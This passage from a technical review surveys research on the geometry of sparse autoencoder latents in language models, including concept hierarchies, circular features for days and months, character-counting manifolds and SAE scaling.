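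The researchers grouped the latents by these values, without using the latents' directions. With two groups, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

Two tests were used to check whether the lobes also occupy different regions of the activation space. In the first, the latents were grouped again, by cosine similarity, and the two groupings were compared. Their agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. In the second, a simple classifier was trained to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy on latents it had not seen was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

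These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of latents even a weak tendency would be many standard deviations from zero. The controls also don't show whether the pattern comes from the model, the text or the SAE. The lobes correspond to kinds of document, and any method that represents documents might group them that way. The SAE could also create some of the similarity. Suppose all activation vectors for code contain a common component $c$ that no latent represents. Training might then add half of $c$ to the directions of many code latents. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, two latents that would have pointed along $a$ and $b$ would instead point along $a + 0.5c$ and $b + 0.5c$, with a cosine similarity of 0.2.

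Latents with similar directions also tended to occur together at layer 0, but less so than at layer 12, which suggests that the model contributes to this tendency. The text was the same, so the difference must come from the model's processing or from differences between the two SAEs. Running the same tests on a transformer with random weights would help to separate these possibilities, since it would keep the text and the training method but remove everything the model learned.

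### The overall shape of the dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and measured its variance along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the cloud varies most. These variances, called eigenvalues, fell roughly as a power law, whereas they would be fairly even if the directions came from a bell-shaped distribution with the same width in every direction. The fall was steepest in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The variance along the hundredth component was therefore about a ninth of the variance along the first at layer 12, and about a third in the early and late layers.

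Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers might compress information into fewer dimensions. However, the eigenvalues of the model's activation vectors fell much more slowly than those of the latents, possibly because every latent counts equally in the cloud of decoder directions, no matter how often it is active. If an SAE has many specialised latents for a topic, the cloud becomes wider in that region even if the topic takes up little of the model's activity. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes at one layer would show how much the slope of the latents' eigenvalues depends on the SAE.

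The paper is less clear about clustering than about this overall shape. In the text, Li and colleagues describe the latents as most strongly clustered in the middle layers, but a figure caption reports reduced "clustering entropy" there, which would mean weaker clustering by the paper's definition. They also say they have not explained why any of the structure forms.

### Categories and hierarchies

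Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, began with a theory of where concepts should lie. They studied the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, rather than SAE latents. Earlier work had defined directions for contrasts such as male and female, but a concept like "animal" has no natural opposite, so they gave each concept its own vector.

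Their theory predicts that a more specific concept adds a vector perpendicular to the general concept's vector. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0), for "bird" (1, 1), and for "fish" (1, −1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". "Bird" is not perpendicular to "animal", because it contains the animal vector. Moving from "bird" to "fish" changes only the second coordinate, which changes which animal the model represents without making it any less likely to write about an animal.

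The theory also predicts that the values of a category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. According to Park and colleagues, this follows if the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the values in some context. For example, if the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on a line with "bird" in the middle, the score for "bird" would always be between the other two, because scores are dot products. "Bird" could then never be the most likely of the three. A simplex doesn't have to be regular, though, and almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the four values as a category.

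Park and colleagues tested the prediction about hierarchies with WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA 3 models and used shuffled vectors as a control. Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the test in Gemma 2B in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. For true pairs, the cosine between the parent's vector and the step to its child was close to but not exactly zero. With shuffled parents it was far from zero, as expected, because the step from an unrelated parent contains the parent's vector with a minus sign. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be −0.71.

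Shuffling the parents shows that a child's vector shares something with its parent's, but this could come from the method used to compute the vectors. Suppose the vector for "animal" is the average of the vectors for its subcategories. Whatever those vectors are, the steps from the average to the subcategories add up to zero, and so do the steps' dot products with the average. If the subcategory vectors are also perpendicular to one another and equally long, every step is perpendicular to the parent, even if the "category" is a random collection of words. Park and colleagues estimate both parents and children from the tokens below them in the hierarchy, so their test could have this problem to the extent that their estimates behave like averages. Invented categories of random words would be a better control than shuffled parents. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language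 Models* also challenges their findings on perpendicular steps and polytopes.

The results also cover only part of the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues examined the unembedding and not the intermediate layers, and that their method requires single-token concepts, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

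### What superposition leaves unexplained

In the simplest version of superposition, overlap between features is only harmful, so there is no reason to expect related features to be close together. Mendel bases an argument on this in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024).

Mendel imagines explaining an activation space to someone who then has to build an equivalent one. The explanation contains a list of features, a clear description of each, and the rule that the model adds up their directions. It doesn't specify the directions, because any nearly perpendicular ones should work. Mendel claims that the copy would contain less information that a model could use than the original, even if every description were perfect and the sums had no error. The person explaining could also send the decoder directions, but they would be an enormous table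 of numbers that neither person understands.

If descriptions of the latents contained everything important, a map of the decoder directions should look random. Mendel's evidence that it doesn't is that related latents cluster, latents in small dictionaries split into similar ones in larger dictionaries, and the days of the week lie on a circle in order. He suggests that each structure might need its own explanation, that a new theory might supplement superposition with rules about where directions are placed, or that a different theory might replace superposition.

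Visible structure alone doesn't show that the model uses it. Mendel raises this problem himself, using the example of a space in which sentences with similar meanings are close together. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and other boats. A clustering method would find groups for "blue" and "boats", but these would follow from the sentences in the dataset and need not be the units by which the space is organised. SAE training may resemble clustering in this respect. To show that placement matters, one would have to move some directions, keep their descriptions the same, and see whether the model performs worse.

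Mendel's argument also allows for a more sophisticated version of superposition, in which correlations between features determine how their directions are arranged. Two lines of work from 2026 develop this idea.

### When overlap helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on real text. Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The features are the words themselves, so the researchers know what they are without using an SAE.

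If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present, the network reconstructs the word as

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the interference from other words, which was only a source of error in the original toy model. But interference can help when words often appear together, as "Christmas" and "December" do. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.4 and a dot product of 0.3 with both "December" and "snow". Without a bias, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.4 when the word appears alone, but 1 when all three words appear, because "December" and "snow" add 0.3 each. If "December" and "snow" appear without "Christmas", the reading is 0.6 when it should be 0, and a negative bias can reduce this error.

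Prieto and colleagues found this pattern for words related to the Beatles. The network explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" in real passages, but reconstructed it very badly when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages containing the word, interference from other words improved the reconstruction.

This arrangement also allows smaller weights. If the network represents 10,000 words separately and uses the ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a length near 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the network keeps only the principal components of the data, the total equals the number of dimensions, which might be 200. Most training procedures penalise large weights (weight decay), so they favour the arrangement with overlap.

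The experiments supported this prediction. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. A smaller experiment used 12 features correlated in a circle, so that each occurred most often with its neighbours. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in that circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions placed them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and those with 12 gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

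The same network can use both strategies. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinear step. So superposition can produce clusters when features are correlated and dimensions are scarce. These clusters can only come from the text and the pressure to compress it, since the network is not a language model and uses no SAE. The same cause could explain the lobes that Li and colleagues found, but a language model learns to predict the next token, not to reconstruct lists of words, and Prieto and colleagues say that their setting doesn't capture the full richness of its representations.

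### Geometry from word counts

Nava and Wyart derive hierarchical structure from even simpler statistics. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn mainly from how often words appear near each other. The relevant quantity for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur together. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. The embedding vectors come from the largest principal components of this table.

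The researchers found that $M$ falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. For a hierarchy of organisms, their fitted curve is $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between the words. The curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart through "animal", and 0.014 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

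For just the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", one can work out the principal components by hand. The table has the same form for all four words, so its main patterns are simple:

| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | 1.967 + 0.166 + 2 × 0.014 = 2.16 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Plants from animals | 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.10 |
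| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Flowers from trees | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Birds from fish | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones, so an embedding with few dimensions captures it first. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for larger balanced trees if co-occurrence always falls with distance. They also checked many small hierarchies from WordNet, and found that both word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the predicted order much better than vectors with shuffled labels.

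They also applied the test of Park and colleagues to vectors built only from the fitted curve. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent. A model can therefore pass this test without a special mechanism for hierarchies. The match doesn't prove that word counts caused the pattern in Gemma. If the test is too easy to pass, as the example of averages suggests, passing it is weak evidence for either explanation. The predicted order from broad to fine divisions is better evidence because it is more specific.

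Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply the same method to time and place. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February occur together about as often as June and July. Shifting every month forward by one therefore leaves the table of co-occurrences almost unchanged. The principal components of such a table are waves over the calendar. The strongest are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, and together they place the months in order on a circle.

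The researchers tested where this pattern comes from by removing the values for all pairs of months from the table, which covered 25,000 words of Wikipedia text. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle, so other words must contain the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

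Changing the text statistics and observing the effect on the geometry gives stronger evidence that the statistics affect the geometry than a resemblance between the two would. But this experiment used word embeddings. The equivalent test for a language model would be to retrain it on altered text and then train an SAE on its activations.

### Structure that comes from the task

How often words occur together can't explain every arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of the 1,000 cities appeared only once, so no cities occurred together more often than others. The network still arranged its city vectors as a map. The researchers used some of the cities to find the directions for the two coordinates, and those directions also gave accurate positions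 for the cities they had left out.

The network depended on this map. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those directions and kept everything else. The structure exists here because the network needs coordinates to calculate the answer. Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing an arrangement with how often its features occur together. If the two match, correlations in the data may be responsible, whereas an arrangement without such correlations suggests that the task is responsible. Both causes could apply in a language model, since months that are close in the calendar occur together and a model also needs their order to answer questions about dates.

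Karkada and colleagues give an example in which a language model's representations reflect more than word counts. "May" is both a month and a common verb, so its overall statistics mix the two uses. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the representations of the months become more circular from one layer to the next. The training text is the same for every layer, so the improvement must come from the model's use of context.

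## Features that occupy circles, curves and other shapes

Months arranged in a circle don't fit the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature has one direction, because a point on a circle needs two coordinates. One could still describe the months with two ordinary features, one for each coordinate, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether to count one two-dimensional feature or two separate ones.

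### A test for multi-dimensional features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, in which case a map of places is two separate features. A feature for dog breeds would also be reducible if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

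Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), would be reducible because the two coordinates are independent. Twelve months on a circle don't split into independent parts. If two coordinates are independent, every value of one occurs with every value of the other, so the points form a grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle has at most four points.

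Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points comes to being reducible. For the separability index, they rotate the axes through many angles, estimate how many bits of information one coordinate gives about the other, and take the minimum. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to any single straight line, meaning within a tenth of the points' typical distance from it. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

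For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475. These numbers are weak evidence on their own, because two perpendicular one-dimensional features that are equally common and never active together would have nearly the same indices, 1 bit and about 0.5. The order of the days around the circle is better evidence, as is what happened when the researchers moved a model's activations to a different position on it.

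### Circles for days and months

An SAE latent has only one decoder direction, so Engels and colleagues looked for groups of latents. Two latents could span a plane, but both would have to be active for most points on a circle. The sparsity penalty is lower when more latents each cover part of the circle, and neighbouring latents then have similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from that group's latents alone and plotted the principal components.

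In GPT-2, this method found days, months and years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around a circle. In the open-weight model Mistral 7B, it found circles of days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 GPT-2 groups when the researchers combined the two indices. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no shape the researchers could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

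To find out whether models use the weekday and month circles, researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so having a circle in its activations doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

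In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the main components of the day's activation vector to a position on a circle. They then moved that position, for example from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a Thursday prompt. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mostly on the angle. Since they had averaged out everything else, the experiment shows that the circle is enough to specify the day, but the model could normally use other information too.

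The researchers had fitted the probe to find a circle, so they repeated the test with the plane from the SAE latents. They measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a lower number means a more successful intervention. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE plane gave −2.01 and the probe −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still worked, at −2.32, but the probe left the two answers about equal, at 0.03.

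Mistral also represents times between the days. It places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. A curved set of points like this, which represents one variable, is called a feature manifold.

### Counting characters along a curve

To predict text with lines of limited width, a model must work out when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to add up token lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word still fits.

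The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count. The 150 average vectors formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear readout could predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 despite the curvature, much as you can tell from your height on a spiral staircase how far you have climbed.

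One advantage of a curve over a line is higher resolution. Suppose the model must fit 150 character counts into vectors of length at most 1. If the counts are evenly spaced along a line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. If each character instead turns the vector by 2° around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.035 apart. If the vector's squared length is split equally between two planes, and each character turns it by 2° in one plane and 14° in the other, they are 0.17 apart, and every vector still has length 1. Matching that spacing on a line would require much longer vectors, and the rescaling step before each component would shrink them, bringing the counts close together again.

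The faster turn also causes interference. In this example, the cosine similarity between two counts falls to −0.05 when they are 13 characters apart but rises again to 0.81 at 26. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall in Haiku's vectors, and showed that it occurs when many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions.

The other advantage is that a model can compare two positions on a curve with a dot product. Each attention head multiplies the vectors by its own matrices, then scores earlier tokens by taking dot products. If the count and width were each stored as a single number, the score would be their product. A count of 60 in a 100-character line would then score higher than a count of 48 in a 50-character line, although the second line is nearly full. On the circle with 2° per character, the score is the cosine of the angle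 between count and width, which is 0.17 for the first line and 0.998 for the second. If the head also rotates the count forward by 10°, its score is highest 5 characters before the end of the line.

Haiku has "boundary heads" that work in roughly this way. In the residual stream, the vectors for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by the matrices of one boundary head, their cosine similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of several heads with different offsets distinguishes the whole range.

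Later layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If the first is plotted horizontally and the second vertically, the word doesn't fit when the point is above the diagonal, so the model can use a single linear boundary to decide whether to break the line. When applied to real text, a boundary derived from average vectors ranked a position with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

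Two interventions confirmed that the counting curve affects predictions. Removing its six dimensions increased the model's loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same setup to open models and reports that size alone doesn't determine how well they predict line breaks, so the mechanism may differ among models as large as Haiku.

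Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Usually two or three were active at once, and blending their directions reproduced the curve with slight kinks. The researchers regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve makes it much easier to understand how the model compares count and width, but they had to know which variable to look for before they could plot it, and the crosscoder didn't require that knowledge.

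### How many latents a circle needs

The simplest case of covering a curve is a circle of radius 1 with $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions and one active latent. The error is largest at a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The best reconstruction of that point is its projection onto either direction, which leaves an error of $\sin(\pi/n)$.

If the SAE can use two neighbouring latents at once, it can reconstruct every point exactly. For a point halfway between their directions, each latent needs an activation of $1/(2\cos(\pi/n))$, so the two activations sum to $1/\cos(\pi/n)$. This sum falls slightly as $n$ grows, so an L1 penalty still gives a larger dictionary a small advantage.

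| Latents | Worst error with one active | Sum of activations halfway, with two active | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0.98 |

A researcher who counts latents would find 32 features here, although the model has only one variable. Each latent could still have a clear description, such as "late March". The number of latents depends on the allowed error, and nothing in the circle makes 32 more correct than 16. More complicated shapes need far more latents. Halving the spacing between directions takes twice as many latents on a curve and four times as many on a surface.

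Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what this does to large dictionaries. In their model, each feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents. The SAE divides its $N$ latents to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and a larger dictionary simply covers rarer features. A curved feature can keep absorbing latents. If it is present on one token in 10, a latent that lowers its loss by 0.001 is worth as much as one that lowers the loss on a feature present on one token in 10,000 by a full 1.

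The researchers assumed that frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary 10 times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this kind of shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

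It isn't clear that real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on each of the higher-dimensional ones. But when the vectors also varied in length, as they do in the cone-shaped features of Engels and colleagues, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a ReLU latent can't select a narrow arc at every length. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent is active within 26° of its direction for vectors of length 1, but within 63° for vectors of length 2.

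Two checks on Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, were inconclusive. The first looked for latents with very close neighbours, which should appear if latents finely cover a circle. With 32 latents on a circle, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.98. Few latents in the SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had neighbours that close, and in one of these SAEs the closest neighbours were dead latents. This is evidence against large numbers of latents on simple curves, but not on higher-dimensional shapes, where neighbours can be further apart. The second check tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents are active. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative.

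### Curvature and reconstruction error

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, links geometry to the errors of real SAEs. It covers 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, Zaher and colleagues estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, then compared this rate with the shape of the layer's activations, including their curvature and intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move within the cloud of activations.

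In the 9B model, improvement was slower in layers with higher curvature, and one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers. A layer's depth in the network could have explained both its curvature and its rate of improvement, so the researchers tested predictions on blocks of neighbouring layers that they had left out. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based on depth alone.

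Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. Among those with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly.

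The "wall" in the title is a practical limit, since the error on the circle approaches zero as the number of directions grows. The largest artificial dictionaries had only 4,096 latents. In Gemma, the researchers could estimate a lower limit on the error for only six layers, and the amount of SAE training varied with dictionary size. Their measurements also describe all of a layer's activations together, which need not have the same shape as its individual features. A sum of many straight features can also look curved if different features are active at nearby points.

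### Capture, shattering and dilution

A dictionary can represent a manifold without dividing it into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three possibilities:

- **Capture:** one small group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold. A circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2) has only positive coordinates, so two latents along the axes can reconstruct every point on it. Both are always active, and their activations give the position.
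- **Shattering:** different latents cover different regions and are rarely active together, as with eight latents that each cover an eighth of a circle.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group is enough for the whole shape.

The researchers tested these possibilities on artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of points from a few of these shapes in a 128-dimensional space, and the SAEs had 512 latents. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few latents could be active and diluted them when many could. They captured the manifolds best with around four active latents. One sparsity setting can't be ideal for every feature in a language model if the features have different numbers of dimensions.

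For the test on a real model, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They chose concepts with a natural order or arrangement, such as temperature, age, colour and days, and wrote prompts for each that varied mainly in that concept. They then added latents one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving even after the number of latents well exceeded the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. The SAEs had therefore diluted the manifolds, even though their overall reconstruction was good.

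Most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" is accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model arranges all years along one curve. The shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly.

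These results also suggest that Engels and colleagues could have missed manifolds by grouping latents with similar directions. Latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and those on opposite sides of a shattered circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded which latents were active together and fitted an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets that separates direct links between pairs from indirect ones. Either a positive link (the two latents tend to be active together) or a negative link (they tend to exclude each other) can indicate that two latents belong to the same manifold.

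The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one latent is active given that another is, both grouped latents by concept, while cosine similarity did not. That comparison used only three latents for each of three concepts, so it doesn't show how well either successful method works on a whole dictionary. Without labels, the Ising method found the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because latents that take part in several manifolds blur the links.

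### A latent for a whole circle

Another approach is to change what a single latent can detect. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that square their inputs. Instead of taking one dot product with the activation vector $x$, each latent adds up squared dot products with several directions:

$$z = \lambda_1 (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + \lambda_2 (v_2 \cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

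With two perpendicular directions and both weights equal to 1, $z$ is the squared length of the part of $x$ that lies in their plane. The points (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) all give $z = 1$, so one latent can detect an entire circle. The value of $z$ doesn't show where on the circle the point is. For the months, it would show that the text mentions a month, but one would need $v_1 \cdot x$ and $v_2 \cdot x$ to tell which.

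Squaring also removes the sign, so $x$ and $-x$ give the same activations. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs the table of products $x_i x_j$ for all pairs of coordinates, since it can't reconstruct $x$ itself. This table has over a million entries when $x$ has 1,024 coordinates, so the researchers rewrite the loss to avoid computing it directly.

Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latent on every second layer of the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. Atomic latents use one direction each, composite latents combine a few from a shared set, and quadratic latents have no such restriction. Quadratic latents had the lowest error and atomic latents the highest. They take this as evidence that multi-dimensional features are common. However, each kind of latent can do everything the more restricted kinds can, so one would expect this order even if most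 features were one-dimensional.

In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most of the composite latents well, and many needed only one. One latent places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another covers "U.S.", with a small cluster for each token of the abbreviation. Without the restriction, nearly all latents used many dimensions, so the composite latents are low-dimensional partly because of the design.

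Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. Unlike the researchers who intervened on days and character counts, they haven't yet tested whether changing what a latent represents changes the model's output.

### What remains linear

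Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that all these shapes lie in small flat subspaces. The months need a plane and the character counts mostly need six dimensions, out of the thousands in a typical residual stream. Engels and colleagues accept this reply. They keep the sparse sum and give up only the assumption of one direction per feature. Their version is

$$x = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + \dots$$

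where each $f_i$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the small subspace for feature $i$. If every list has one entry, this is the original formula.

The original formula still works if one treats the two coordinates of a circle as separate features. But the axes could be at any angle in the plane, and whatever the angle, neither coordinate would correspond to a concept that people or later layers use separately. The definition of an irreducible feature is meant to rule out splitting a circle this way.

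Under the broader hypothesis, more of a direction doesn't always mean more of a concept. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Adding the vectors for Monday and Thursday produces a vector less than half as long as either, pointing exactly midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, rather than Thursday or a mixture of the two days. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers often get unreliable results when they try to change a model's behaviour by adding a single latent's direction.

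The broader hypothesis also predicts less, because a flat subspace with enough dimensions can contain any shape. It rules out some results only if the subspaces are small and their contributions add, so that the vector for a given month stays the same whatever else the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues' intervention on the character count is some evidence that contributions add, because it worked without changing the rest of the activation vector, although they demonstrated this on a single prompt.

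## Whether there is one correct dictionary

A circle of months has no correct number of latents, since 16 and 32 both describe it. Features that each have a single direction could still have one correct dictionary, containing exactly those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. For an SAE, this means that retraining gives the same latents, a wider dictionary adds no new information, and no latent is a combination of simpler ones. A canonical dictionary could serve as an inventory of what a model represents. Existing SAEs meet none of the three conditions, partly because of how researchers train them and perhaps also because models have no such inventory.

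### Wider dictionaries

In one of their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 text. A larger dictionary instead had three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The three latents might be separate features that the smaller dictionary had too few latents to represent, or they might be pieces of a single feature.

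To tell these cases apart, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so as a shortcut the researchers treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

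By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new, so small dictionaries are incomplete. One of the new latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent is active, the smallest SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

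Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine the smaller SAE's latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination, and only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine for the same reason it favoured the diagonal latent earlier, although they add no information.

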